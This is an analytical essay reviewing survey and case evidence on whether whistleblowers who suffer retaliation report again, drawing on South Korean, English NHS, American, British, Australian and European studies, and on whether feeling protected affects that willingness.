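Nearly everyone in the survey said they had been badly harmed. Park and Lewis don't publish how many people chose each score, but the average and standard deviation limit the possibilities. Let *k* be how far a person's score falls below 5. The average of *k* is 0.63, and the average of *k*² is 0.98² + 0.63², or about 1.36, so the average of *k*² − *k* is about 0.73. For each person, *k*² − *k* is 6 if they chose 2, 12 if they chose 1, and never less than zero. So at most about 12% of the sample, or 15 people, can have chosen 1 or 2, and at most 7 can have chosen 1. By similar reasoning, more than half must have chosen 5.

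The prediction of 4.6 for people with the lowest harm score therefore applies to a handful of people at most. In effect, the survey compares very badly harmed whistleblowers with slightly less badly harmed ones. If most of the discouragement comes with the first serious harm, the survey could easily miss a large difference in willingness to report again between people who suffered such harm and people who did not.

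Whistleblowers elsewhere have often fared much better. In a national study of Australian public-sector whistleblowers, 22% said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly (Crime and Corruption Commission, 2007). In a later Australian study described by IBAC, Victoria's anti-corruption commission, the figure was 41%, and 81% had experienced some negative repercussion. A sample with such varied experiences would be far more suitable for measuring the effect of harm than one in which most people gave the maximum score.

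The health study gives some idea of what people in South Korea meant when they said they had been badly harmed. Park and Lewis asked people how much they had experienced each of 36 problems, from insomnia to suicidal feelings, in the previous six months. Emotional problems scored highest, averaging 3.09 out of 5. People who had been dismissed scored higher on all 36 problems, but the difference was statistically significant for only seven, including suicidal feelings, helplessness and difficulty concentrating.

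Income was more closely related to health than dismissal was. Before they reported, 60 of the 127 lived in households that earned less than 3.9 million won a month (about $3,400), and by the time of the survey, 85 did. Lower household income was associated with worse health of every kind that Park and Lewis measured, and once they took income into account, dismissal no longer had a significant effect. Poor health can also reduce income, which may explain some of this relationship.

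If perceived harm depends on money in the same way, it is a poor measure of retaliation. A dismissed accountant who finds an equally good job may rate her harm lower than a colleague who kept his post but lost his promotion and overtime. Comparing the 81 dismissed people with the other 46 on willingness to report again would better measure the effect of retaliation itself, although the 46 included nine conscripts and two students, who had no ordinary job to lose.

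The time since the report may also explain part of the link between harm and willingness to report again. Physical, behavioural and emotional problems were milder among people who had reported longer ago. Someone who reported 15 years earlier may therefore look back on the harm less bitterly and also feel readier to report again. The equation for willingness includes neither the time since the report nor income.

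### Problems with the willingness score

The regret statement is the weaker half of the willingness measure because it concerns only the past. Park and Lewis treated the two statements as measures of one attitude, and the answers did tend to agree. Their published reliability of 0.729 implies a correlation of about 0.57, so the answer to one statement accounts for only about a third of the variation in the answer to the other.

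Combining answers to the two statements could therefore hide how harm affects each. Harm might make people regret reporting without changing whether they would do it again, or it might make them less willing to report again without making them regret having reported. Only the second would be a serious problem for a legislator who wants people to keep reporting. Separate results would distinguish these cases.

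A single survey also can't establish the direction of the effect, because someone who has come to regret reporting may describe the harm as worse than they would have at the time. A bad month could also lead someone both to describe the harm as worse and to say they are less willing to report again. Park and Lewis acknowledge that, because the researchers surveyed some people in person, a few may have given the answer that sounded more admirable.

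### The English health service

Data from England's National Health Service (NHS) cover many more people, who are also far less likely to have been harmed. NHS organisations appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who staff can go to with concerns in confidence. Guardians have recorded staff answers to the question "Would you speak up again?" for seven years. The table gives the figures from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data*.

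| Year | Answers received | Yes | No | Maybe | I don't know | Cases involving detriment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 4,455 | 85.3% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| 2020/21 | 6,138 | 84.6% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| 2021/22 | 5,939 | 85.3% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| 2022/23 | 7,204 | 83.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| 2023/24 | 8,441 | 79.8% | 2.7% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
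| 2024/25 | 9,435 | 79.6% | 3.1% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| 2025/26 | 10,387 | 75.9% | 2.8% | 7.0% | 14.3% | 2.9% |

The share who said yes fell by more than nine percentage points, while the share who said no stayed near 3% and the share who said "I don't know" more than doubled. Over a slightly longer period, recorded detriment also fell, from 5.1% of cases in 2017/18 to 2.9%.

Willingness fell while detriment became rarer, but this does not show that harm has no effect on willingness. The National Guardian's Office does not break the answers down by whether the person suffered detriment, and so few cases involve detriment that even a very large effect would barely show in the total.

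If people who suffered detriment were as likely as anyone else to answer the question, they would make up 2.9% of the answers in 2025/26. If only 40% of them said yes, about 77% of everyone else would have to say yes to produce the overall figure of 75.9%. Roughly halving the willingness of harmed staff would therefore lower the overall figure by only about one percentage point, far less than it has moved over the seven years for other reasons.

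The people who answered may not be typical either. In 2025/26, guardians received answers in 10,387 of 37,770 cases, or about 27%. Staff who left after their managers retaliated may never have answered, and others may have answered before the retaliation began. Guardians also record only the detriment they hear about. They may hear about some of it because, for example, a nurse comes to them after her manager has punished her for an earlier report. Her case would count as detriment, but she would already have spoken up a second time.

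Most of these cases also differ from the whistleblowing in the South Korean survey. In 2025/26, only 17.5% involved patient safety or the quality of care, while 41.3% involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour. Some of the latter would be personal grievances rather than whistleblowing under the definition used here. A nurse who complains to a guardian about a rude colleague risks much less than someone named in a national newspaper, so it is unsurprising that few people in her position rule out reporting again.

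Some of the recent rise in uncertainty may only reflect how guardians recorded unclear answers after they began using a new records system. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026), the system came into use in April 2025. "I don't know" accounted for 11.6% of answers in the quarter before the change and 15.5% in the quarter after it. By the last quarter of 2025/26, it had dropped back to 11.9%, and the share who said yes had recovered to 80.3%. The new system cannot explain the whole decline in yes answers, because their share had already fallen from 85.3% to 79.6% before the change.

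Falling confidence that managers will act is a plausible cause of the rest. In the 2025 staff survey, 61.5% of staff felt safe raising a concern, but only 47.6% believed their organisation would act on it. If this is the cause, the problem would be more that people doubt reporting will help than that they fear harm. That fits a pattern in which people become unsure rather than refuse outright.

The guardians' figures could be much more useful for studying harm if answers were reported separately for cases that involved detriment and those that didn't. There were 1,104 detriment cases in 2025/26, which at an average response rate would give about 300 answers from people who said they had suffered for speaking up. That is more than twice the size of the South Korean sample, and there would be a comparison group of about 10,000.

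### Comparing people with and without retaliation

An American survey did make this comparison. The Ethics Research Center, a nonprofit now part of the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), regularly surveys private-sector employees about misconduct at work. In its 2013 survey, 63% of employees who had seen misconduct had reported it, and 21% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation.

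The Ethics Research Center's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) found that 86% of reporters who had experienced retaliation said they would report again, while 14% said they were more likely to ignore wrongdoing next time. Among reporters who had not experienced retaliation, 5% expected to ignore it.

Reluctance to report again was nearly three times as common among people who had faced retaliation, although a large majority in both groups remained willing. This agrees fairly well with the South Korean survey. Including people who reported without suffering for it is a major advantage of these data.

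Retaliation might account for a little over a quarter of all the reluctance to report again among people who have already reported once, if it caused the whole difference between those who suffered it and those who didn't. If 21% of reporters suffer retaliation and 14% of them are reluctant, compared with 5% of the other 79%, then about 6.9% of all reporters are reluctant. Without retaliation, the figure would be 5%.

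Retaliation may not have caused the whole difference, because it is concentrated in companies with weak ethics programmes. Where programmes were most effective, 4% of reporters experienced retaliation and 84% of employees who saw misconduct reported it. Where they were ineffective or missing, the figures were 53% and 33%. Reporters who suffered retaliation therefore tended to work in places that discouraged reporting in other ways too, and some might have been reluctant to report again even without the retaliation.

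The survey also has a bias in the other direction, because its findings represent people in the workforce. It probably missed many people who had lost their jobs over a report and never found another. If they are more reluctant to report again than people who kept working, the true gap would be wider than nine points. The retaliation in the survey was probably also much milder, on average, than what the South Koreans went through, since it did not have to involve dismissal or publicity.

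Among employees who believed that their company retaliated against reporters, 78% said they would report misconduct in future, compared with 96% of those who believed it did not. The figure was 86% among people who had themselves suffered retaliation. It was probably higher than 78% because all of them had already reported at least once, while the employees who believed their company retaliated could include people who would never have reported anything. The 86% figure therefore doesn't show that retaliation does little damage. Of the employees who had seen misconduct and kept quiet, 53% gave fear or knowledge of retaliation as a reason, so much of the damage may fall on colleagues who see what happens to a whistleblower.

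The Ethics Research Center's figures are another reason to be wary of all these percentages. Even among employees who thought their company retaliated, 78% said they would report in future, but only 63% of employees who had seen misconduct had reported it. The two groups are not the same people, but the gap suggests that many who say they would report misconduct won't do so when they see it. If retaliation makes people more likely to abandon their intention to report, it could reduce actual reporting by more than the nine-point gap in what they say.

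The 2013 comparison is hard to apply to more recent surveys because the measured rate of retaliation has changed so much. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the American rate at 44%, about double the 21% measured in 2013. ECI's chief executive, Patricia Harned, later told Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, that nearly eight in ten Americans who reported misconduct had experienced retaliation. ECI's *Global Business Ethics Survey 2023* (2023) put the worldwide rate at 46%, and ECI notes that it had changed its questions about retaliation in the two most recent rounds. If the newer questions pick up milder treatment, such as a manager's coldness, the people now counted as victims of retaliation may be less discouraged on average than those counted in 2013.

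## What do people actually do after a first report?

When a first report achieves nothing, many people raise the same concern again, usually with someone further removed from the wrongdoing. The most detailed evidence on this comes from callers to a British advice line. They are not typical whistleblowers, because people tend to call when something has gone wrong. Researchers know much less about whether people who suffered for one report later report a different wrong.

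### A thousand calls for advice

Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, keeps notes on its callers so that its advisers can continue a case when someone phones back. *Whistleblowing* (2013), by the charity and the University of Greenwich, analyses 1,000 of these files, covering calls from August 2009 to December 2010. The researchers recorded whom each caller had told and in what order, how management had treated the caller, and what had happened to the wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) analyses the same files in more detail.

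The files describe what callers said they had done, so they are much closer to behaviour than a survey of intentions. Of the 1,000 callers, 132 only planned to raise a concern and 868 had already raised one. Of those 868, 484 (56%) had done so at least twice. Of those 484, 142 (29%) had done so at least three times, and 22 of those 142 (15%) had done so four times, which was as far as the researchers counted.

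These falling numbers may mostly reflect when people phoned, though Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich interpret them as a loss of motivation. Callers wanted to know what to do next, and the vast majority never phoned back to say what they had done. Someone who called after one attempt counts as having reported once, even if she later wrote to a regulator.

The researchers also recorded how far people had got in reporting when they first phoned, this time including attempts they only intended to make. The two sets of figures are very similar.

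| Number of attempts | Share of the 868 who had raised a concern | Share of all 1,000 at their first call |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
| One | 44% | 38% |
| Two | 39% | 39% |
| Three | 14% | 15% |
| Four | 3% | 3% |

The 56% is therefore a minimum for these callers, and we can't tell from the files how many gave up. The share who try again could easily be lower among whistleblowers in general, because people whose first report worked, or who had decided to drop the matter, had little reason to phone an advice line. Vandekerckhove and Phillips acknowledge the bias towards unsuccessful cases, but the absence of people who gave up without calling matters more for this question.

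Surveys of ordinary employees avoid some of this bias. In a Norwegian public-sector study by Skivenes and Trygstad (2010), which Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe, 36% had reported again after their first report brought no improvement or explanation. The average number of attempts was 1.9 in one Australian survey and 4.3 in another, compared with 1.74 among the British callers. The Australian surveys recorded the sequence of reports differently, which may explain the gap between their averages. Repeating a concern is evidently common, but its measured frequency depends heavily on how researchers count.

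### Whom people tell next

Most callers started with their line manager. By the third attempt, hardly anyone went back there.

| Recipient | First attempt (868 people) | Second (483) | Third (141) | Fourth (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrongdoer | 7% | 1.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 16% | 9% |
| Audit, compliance or a hotline | 4% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
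| Formal grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 25% | 27% |
| Union | 2% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 21% | 18% |
| Other outside body, such as the police | 2.5% | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Media | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 9% |

These figures come from Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich. Their totals for the second and third attempts are each one lower than those in the later analysis. The columns leave out a few recipients whom the researchers could not classify.

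Vandekerckhove and Phillips argue that people look for a more independent recipient with each report, rather than simply moving from inside the organisation to outside it. Audit and compliance departments, hotlines, regulators and other outside bodies together received 10% of first reports, 32% of second reports and 48% of third reports. Of the 93 people whose last recorded recipient was a regulator, only 18 had gone there first. Another 27 had gone to their line manager and then straight to the regulator, and 12 had gone from higher management to the regulator.

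In this account, people use each response to judge who might be able to stop the wrongdoing, though callers could be slow to give up on their managers. Some went to higher management twice, and 60% of third attempts to raise a concern were still internal.

The grievance procedure fits this account poorly. It was the most common choice at the third attempt, but it is not very independent because the employer runs it. It also requires the employee to prove a complaint, whereas a whistleblower is a witness passing on information. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that people often filed a grievance because they had suffered retaliation, so some of these third attempts were at least partly complaints about the caller's own treatment, which are different from escalation.

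The order in which people usually report also undermines confidentiality. Of the 66 people who ended with audit, compliance or a hotline, only 12 had gone there first. Most of the others had already told a manager, who could easily guess who made the later report even if the hotline protected the caller's name.

People seem less persistent when they are asked about hypothetical cases. In an experiment by Mansbach and Bachner (2010), summarised by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, Israeli nurses said how willing they would be to report possible harm to patients, first to the wrongdoer, then to an ethics committee, a professional body and the press. They were less willing at each step. Since each step also took the concern further from the ward, we can't tell whether the nurses were reluctant to report again or to involve outsiders.

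### How employers respond to each attempt

Callers who persisted described harsher retaliation. The table covers only people who mentioned how management had actually responded to them.

| Response to the caller | After the first attempt (297 people) | After the second (176) | After the third (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal reprisal, such as ostracism | 22% | 12% | 6% |
| Blocked resources, such as email or training | 15% | 15% | 6% |
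| Formal reprisal, such as demotion or suspension | 33% | 39% | 50% |
| Dismissal | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Support | 7% | 5% | 6% |

These percentages overstate the risk, because most callers mentioned no response at all. If those callers suffered no retaliation, about 32% of everyone who raised a concern suffered some after the first attempt, 35% after the second and 36% after the third. Retaliation became only slightly more common with each attempt, but it became more severe, as formal reprisals and dismissals rose from 19% to 25% and then 32%.

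The third report did not necessarily cause the dismissal. A disciplinary process that begins after the first report may take months, and the employee may report twice more before it ends. Smith (2014), whom Vandekerckhove and Phillips discuss, similarly argues that retaliation after a late external report may just continue what had already begun internally. People in the worst disputes may also be more likely to keep reporting.

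Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich advise that going to a regulator at the second or third attempt lowers the chance of dismissal, though it raises the chance of a formal reprisal. This advice is based on very few cases, and Vandekerckhove and Phillips found no statistically significant difference in retaliation between reports to regulators and reports to other recipients.

The prospects of a concern being addressed improved with each attempt, but few callers said the wrongdoing had stopped. The share who said nothing was being done fell from 74% after the first attempt to 63% after the second and 44% after the third. The share who had confidence in an investigation rose from 10% to 19% and then 34%. The share who said the wrongdoing had stopped stayed at about 5% throughout.

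Continuing to report seems to lead to better outcomes, but all of the early improvement may come from reporting to a different recipient. Vandekerckhove and Phillips counted an outcome as positive if the caller trusted the investigation or the wrongdoing had stopped.

| Recipient | Positive outcome at first attempt | Positive outcome at second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
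| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |
| All recipients | 16% of 639 | 25% of 288 |

The share of callers reporting a positive outcome rose from 16% at the first attempt to 25% at the second. The move towards regulators and outside bodies could explain this rise. If each type of recipient had been as effective the second time as the first, that move alone would have raised the share to about 27%. Telling the same kind of person twice seems to achieve little. However, the numbers for regulators and outside bodies are small, and people may have taken their strongest cases there.

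### Does retaliation or inaction do more to stop people?

Inaction seems to have prompted more of these calls than retaliation did. In 62% of the 868 cases, the caller mentioned no response from management, and Vandekerckhove and Phillips infer that these people phoned mainly because reporting had not worked. They were asking for advice about what to do next, so they had not given up. Rothschild and Miethe's American interviews suggest that retaliation can also make people more determined. Both inaction and retaliation can therefore lead people to escalate, at least among those who stay in touch with a support service.

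Neither analysis of the advice-line files compares the number of attempts made by callers who suffered retaliation with the number made by callers whom management ignored. The closest measure is how callers described their own position. Of the 327 who mentioned it after a first attempt, 7% felt unable to speak up again and 10% had resigned. Among 58 people after a third attempt, the figures were 7% and 15%. The data probably undercount people who felt unable to speak up again, because someone who had decided to keep quiet would be unlikely to phone for advice on reporting.

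To learn what stops people from reporting, we also need to hear from those who said nothing. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, ed., 2008) reports a survey of 7,663 officials in 118 government agencies. Among those who thought they had seen very or extremely serious wrongdoing, 29% neither reported it nor otherwise acted on it. This share was below 10% in some agencies and above 50% in others.

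The survey asked people who had direct knowledge of wrongdoing why they had not reported it, and they could give several reasons. Among the 2,981 whose jobs did not require them to report, 38% said they didn't think anything would be done, which was the most common reason. Fear of reprisal from any source came second, at 24%. Some said they lacked evidence (21%) or knew that someone else had already reported the problem (19%).

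A Canadian survey of federal employees also found that more people stayed silent because they thought speaking up was futile than because they feared reprisal, but the gap was smaller. According to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *The Sound of Silence* (2016), 54% of those who took no action felt that speaking up would make no difference, and 45% feared reprisal. The survey is only indirect evidence about whistleblowing, because these employees were explaining their silence about harassment and other inappropriate behaviour, and many would have been complaining about their own treatment.

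Both surveys support Tom Devine's view that the belief that reporting is futile deters people more than fear does. The 2013 American survey of company employees supports it less strongly, since 53% of those who kept quiet gave fear or knowledge of retaliation as a reason. Fear could easily be the bigger obstacle in some workplaces, or in private companies generally. People may also be less embarrassed to say that a report was pointless than that they were afraid.

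Fear matters most when the wrongdoing involves someone senior. Among the Australians who kept quiet because they feared the wrongdoer, 82% were thinking of wrongdoing that involved their supervisor or a more senior manager. Internal reports are often least likely to work in these cases, so the same person may well expect both failure and punishment.

A simple model shows why these two obstacles are hard to rank. Suppose that someone reports only if

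*p* × *B* > *q* × *C*

where *p* is the chance that reporting stops the wrongdoing, *B* is how much she values stopping it, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is how much retaliation would cost her. If the inspector thinks that *p* is close to zero, even a small risk will keep her quiet, and she can truthfully say that reporting would be pointless. But she might also report despite a low *p* if there were no risk at all. Her answer to a survey tells us which obstacle she noticed, but not which one an employer would have to remove.

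The model also helps to explain escalation. After the plant manager ignores her, the inspector has good reason to lower her estimate of *p* for him, but much less reason to lower it for the regulator. If the plant then dismisses her, it has already done much of the harm included in *C*.

The Australian survey asked people who had kept quiet what would have made them more likely to report. They rated nine measures, including training for managers, support from co-workers and a guarantee of anonymity, on a scale from 1 ("make no difference") to 4 ("guarantee reporting"). Every measure averaged between 1.9 and 2.2, where 2 meant "somewhat increase likelihood". We would expect such similar ratings if most people faced more than one obstacle.

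People who did report also gave more weight to correcting the problem than to legal protection. On a four-point scale of importance, those reporting outside their job duties rated the belief that their report would correct the problem at 3.1 on average, expected support from management at 2.8 and legal protection at 2.4. Managers at some of the same agencies guessed that legal protection would score 3.1. However, these ratings come only from people who decided to report, so they mostly leave out people who need protection before they will speak.

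Retaliation doesn't always convince people that reporting is futile. Near and Jensen (1983) studied 72 people who had complained of sex discrimination and found that retaliation had little influence on how effective they thought the process had been. We can't tell from this finding whether those who suffered retaliation complained again, because it concerns people's judgment of the process.

### Reporting a different wrong

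The Australian survey found a much larger link between bad treatment and willingness to report again than the surveys discussed earlier. Of all those who had reported wrongdoing, 90% said they were at least "somewhat" likely to do so again, compared with 59% of those who said they had been treated badly. This gap of 31 percentage points would be wider if the 90% figure left out the badly treated people. The gap in the American survey was nine points.

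This result deserves considerable weight because the Australian sample, unlike the South Korean one, included many people who had not been treated badly. The Australian sample also excluded people who had left the public service, some of whom had probably fared worse. Harm may therefore reduce willingness to report again considerably more than the South Korean results suggest, though the Australian figures are not adjusted for other differences between the groups.

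They are still stated intentions, but one of the reasons people gave for keeping quiet comes closer to behaviour. Of the 2,981 people who had not reported wrongdoing, 6.6% (about 200) cited their own bad experience of reporting in the past. These people had apparently reported before, then said nothing when they next saw wrongdoing. Slightly more, 7.8%, cited other people's bad experiences.

We can't tell from those 200 people what share stayed silent after a bad experience, because Brown doesn't say how many others had an equally bad experience and reported the next wrong anyway. The share would be half if there were 200 others, but only a tenth if there were 1,800. A "bad experience" could also mean that managers ignored the report, so the 200 cases don't isolate the effect of retaliation.

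None of these studies measured how often people who suffered retaliation later reported different wrongdoing. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because we would most need this figure to tell whether retaliation silences people in the long run. Each advice-line file tracks a single concern, and the Australian and Canadian surveys covered past decisions without tracing anyone from one report to the next.

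Court records might fill part of the gap. The US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf when a company has defrauded it, and successful plaintiffs receive a share of the money recovered. A nurse who sues one hospital over false billing and later sues a different employer over another fraud has made two reports, and both become public once the court unseals them.

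However, a count of repeat plaintiffs would need careful interpretation. One person may sue several companies over the same scheme, which is closer to a single report with many targets. Some plaintiffs are outsiders who look for fraud in public data and have no employer to retaliate against them. The reward may also attract people who would not otherwise report. To measure the effect of retaliation, researchers would have to find out how each plaintiff's employer responded to the first case, then compare how often those who suffered retaliation and those who didn't filed again.

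Company hotline records have different weaknesses as a measure of repeat reporting. A hotline operator could count how often the same employee reports different matters, but many callers are anonymous, and a second call may only be a request for news about the first report. Employees who are fired after their first report also disappear from the records. A low rate of repeat reporting among people who suffered retaliation might therefore mean that they were afraid to report again, or just that they no longer worked there.

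## Are whistleblowers who feel protected more willing to report again?

The evidence doesn't show that whistleblowers who feel protected are more willing to report again. They may well be, but researchers have rarely asked the same people both whether they felt protected and whether they would report again. Studies do show that many whistleblowers who think the formal protection system failed them still favour reporting, so high willingness to report again is a poor sign that protection works.

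### What Park and Lewis inferred

Park and Lewis included the statement "I do not regret what I did" in their measure of willingness to report again because, they argued, whistleblowers' answers about regret partly reflect how satisfied they were with the protection system as a whole. They did not ask the 127 South Koreans directly how satisfied they were with protection.

If the willingness score already includes satisfaction, we can't use it to test whether satisfaction affects willingness. Willingness probably doesn't reflect satisfaction much anyway. The meat-plant inspector could have no regrets about exposing the relabelled chicken and still think the courts treated her disgracefully. In the survey, people agreed on average that they would report again, although employers had dismissed 81 of the 127. If their willingness reflected satisfaction much, we would have to conclude that the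 system had served them fairly well.

Park and Lewis also conclude that compensation may not be enough to make people willing to report again. They want legislators to make retaliation a serious crime and give whistleblowers easy access to injunctions. These proposals may be sensible, but the survey doesn't support them, because the equation for willingness to report again includes no measure of compensation or any other remedy.

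Many respondents also had little formal protection to judge. They had reported at various times since 1990, but South Korea passed its main protection acts in 2001 and 2011. The 2011 act covers only reports made after it took effect that September. On average, respondents answered the survey six years after reporting, so the average report was made between late 2007 and early 2011, before the 2011 act took effect.

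### What the South Korean acts offer

South Korea had no formal system for reporting public-sector wrongdoing until it passed the Anti-Corruption Act in 2001, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *Three Features of an Effective Whistleblower Protection System*. That summary is based on work with the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, the Korean agency in charge. *Evaluating the effectiveness of whistleblower protection* (Kaçiku Baljija and Min, 2023) describes the current anti-corruption law, under which whistleblowers can ask the Commission to protect their jobs and arrange police protection. They may also receive a reward if their report saves or recovers public money.

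The *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011) extended protection to reports about health, safety, the environment, consumer interests and fair competition, including reports about private companies.

| Protection | What the 2011 act provided when it passed |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Up to three years in prison, or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $26,000), for revealing a whistleblower's identity without consent |
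| Ban on retaliation | Up to two years in prison for dismissing a whistleblower, and up to one year for milder retaliation such as demotion or bullying; a fine is the alternative in both cases |
| Early intervention | If retaliation looks very likely, the Commission recommends that the employer hold off |
| Restoration | The Commission orders the employer to undo the retaliation and make up lost pay within 30 days |
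| Burden of proof | The law presumes that any disadvantage within two years of the report is retaliation |
| Relief money | The Commission may pay for medical treatment, moving, legal costs and lost wages |
| Contracts | Any clause that forbids such reporting is void |

According to the Commission's 2023 commentary on the act, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서*, people can report violations of 471 laws under the act, up from 180 in 2011. The commentary also cites a Seoul High Court ruling that makes the presumption of retaliation hard to rebut, because an employer must show clear reasons why it would have punished the employee even if none of the events surrounding the report had happened. UNDP notes that whistleblowers can now also report through a lawyer at public expense.

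However, some of the act's limits affect people like those Park and Lewis surveyed. Its list of recipients doesn't include journalists, although a presidential decree can add to it. The Commission may refuse protection if the media had already covered the matter and the report added no new evidence. It may also refuse if someone reports the same matter again, without good reason, after learning the result. An inspector who keeps escalating because she disagrees with the regulator's finding could therefore lose her claim to protection.

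Few whistleblowers in South Korea ask for protection. Kaçiku Baljija and Min count 11 requests in 2011 and 124 in 2020, when the Commission received 4,428 reports of corruption. That is fewer than three requests for every 100 reports. The other whistleblowers may not have needed protection, may not have known about it, or may not have believed it would work. Kaçiku Baljija and Min can't tell which, and they list whistleblowers' own experiences among the missing or unavailable data. A Korean-language study may have filled this gap since.

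### What people say about a protection agency

The United States has much better data on what users think. Federal employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. They must show that they made a report the law protects, that their employer knew about it, and that the employer then took or threatened action against them because of the report. Examiners screen each complaint and close it if any of this is missing. The rest go to investigators, and the office can then press the employer to remedy the retaliation.

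*Whistleblower Protection* (1993), by the US Congress's auditing office (GAO), reports a survey of 945 people whose complaints the Office of Special Counsel had closed. About 70% (roughly 660 people) replied. Of the respondents, 81% rated the Office of Special Counsel low for overall effectiveness, and 76% thought it had acted in their employer's interest, rather than neutrally or in their own.

The ratings varied considerably with the outcome of the complaint. GAO does not report how many people had employers who took corrective action, but the response rate implies about 50.

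| | Closed at first screening (513 people) | Closed after investigation (99) | Corrective action (about 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the office low overall | 85% | 68% | 37% |
| Called the result unfavourable | 86% | 73% | 41% |
| Received little or none of the information they needed | 62% | 33% | 22% |
| Thought the office acted in the employer's interest | 79% | 66% | 35% |

About 93% of respondents said that protection against retaliation was inadequate, but 57% strongly supported the idea that employees in their agency should report misconduct. So at least half of all respondents held both views, which means that at least 54% or so of those who thought protection was inadequate still strongly supported reporting.

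Of these surveys, GAO's comes closest to measuring satisfaction with protection and willingness to report in the same people. But respondents said whether employees in general should report, which is easier to endorse than reporting again oneself. GAO's main findings also give the two figures separately, so we can't tell whether the few respondents who thought protection was adequate were more in favor of reporting than the rest.

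Another answer suggests more reluctance. Of the respondents who still worked at the agency they had reported, over 60% said they would not take new misconduct to their supervisor or other managers. This answer is unusually relevant because it is about making a new report. But these respondents may have lost trust only in their managers and still be willing to go to an inspector or a journalist.

The Office of Special Counsel has run its own surveys since then, and at least one produced even worse ratings. *Whistleblowers Give Special Counsel Dismal Reviews*, a press release from PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, reports the responses of people who filed retaliation complaints in the 2005 fiscal year. Fewer than 6% were satisfied with the results and 89% were dissatisfied. PEER also says that the office had not found in favour of any whistleblower. If so, the survey cannot distinguish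 dissatisfaction with the office from disappointment at losing.

A 1994 law requires the U.S. Office of Special Counsel to survey its users every year. The office asks them up to 10 questions, according to its *Supporting Supplement B*. In a public notice, it lists the topics as the timeliness and clarity of its communications, the progress and outcome of claims, and overall satisfaction. It does not list willingness to report again.

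### Interviews in Australia and Europe

Australian researchers asked about both protection and reporting again in *Understanding and responding to victimisation of whistleblowers* (Dussuyer, Smith and colleagues, 2018), a study funded by the Australian Institute of Criminology's grants programme. They collected interviews and written answers from 36 whistleblowers and interviewed 21 people whose jobs involved handling reports. None of these people considered the law effective in preventing retaliation. Even so, about half of the whistleblowers said emphatically that they would report the misconduct again, while the rest said they never would.

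Nobody in the study thought the law worked, so that opinion can't explain why half would report again and half would not. People may still have differed in how badly they thought the law had failed, and a finer scale might have shown a link between those differences and their willingness to report again.

The sample is also small and unusual. Of the 36 participants, 12 came from the 250 users a misconduct hotline invited, and 24 came through a support group. All of them had left the organisation where the misconduct took place. Most of the reports concerned workplace grievances such as bullying, which Australian whistleblowing laws mostly don't cover, so some participants were probably judging a law that had never applied to them.

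More recent European interviews suggest that people feel protected when their report achieves something. For VoiceGuard's *Needs Analysis*, from an EU-funded project, researchers interviewed 16 whistleblowers in six countries in autumn 2025. All had reported after the EU's whistleblower directive took effect. VoiceGuard's percentages imply that 13 of them answered the questions about protection, five in Luxembourg and eight elsewhere. Three of the five in Luxembourg felt protected from retaliation, compared with one of the eight elsewhere.

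All four people who felt protected had seen their report lead to concrete changes. Of the nine who did not feel protected, three had seen changes and six had not. VoiceGuard calls this a strong statistical association, but if feeling protected and seeing changes were unrelated, chance would still produce a link at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The people in Luxembourg had all reported internally, so they may have been judging their employers as much as the law.

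The interview topics that VoiceGuard lists don't include willingness to report again. The figures from NHS guardians in England show how many people would speak up again, but not how well protected each of them felt. None of these studies compares satisfaction and willingness person by person, though another study may.

### Why satisfaction is hard to treat as a cause

Even if a survey found that satisfied whistleblowers were more willing to report again, satisfaction might not be the reason. The outcome of a case affects how people rate the agency that handled it, and probably also whether they would report again. The Office of Special Counsel told GAO that people were dissatisfied because they weren't getting corrective action, and that this was largely because their cases didn't meet the legal requirements. GAO replied that the office should find out the reasons rather than guess.

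The result could be misleading. In an invented example, 100 people win their cases and 100 lose. Winners are more willing to report again than losers, but satisfaction makes no difference within either group.

| Invented example | Satisfied with the agency | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 60 people, 80% willing | 40 people, 80% willing |
| Lost | 10 people, 50% willing | 90 people, 50% willing |
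| Everyone | 76% willing | 59% willing |

The share of whistleblowers willing to report again is 17 percentage points higher among those who are satisfied, only because most of them won. Comparing people with the same outcome would remove this false effect of satisfaction, but it would also remove a real benefit of protection, since a protection system exists largely to help people win back their jobs. Researchers therefore need to decide whether to measure the effect of feeling well treated or the effect of the whole system, including its remedies.

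Also, most people who use these systems have already been harmed. In GAO's survey, 86% said that retaliation had taken place. If the plant manager leaves the inspector alone because he fears prosecution, the law has protected her completely, but she never files a complaint and no agency surveys her. Surveys of users therefore leave out the cases in which deterrence worked. Comparing users with other whistleblowers would not solve this problem, because users have usually suffered more and so could be less willing to report again even if the agency had helped them a great deal.

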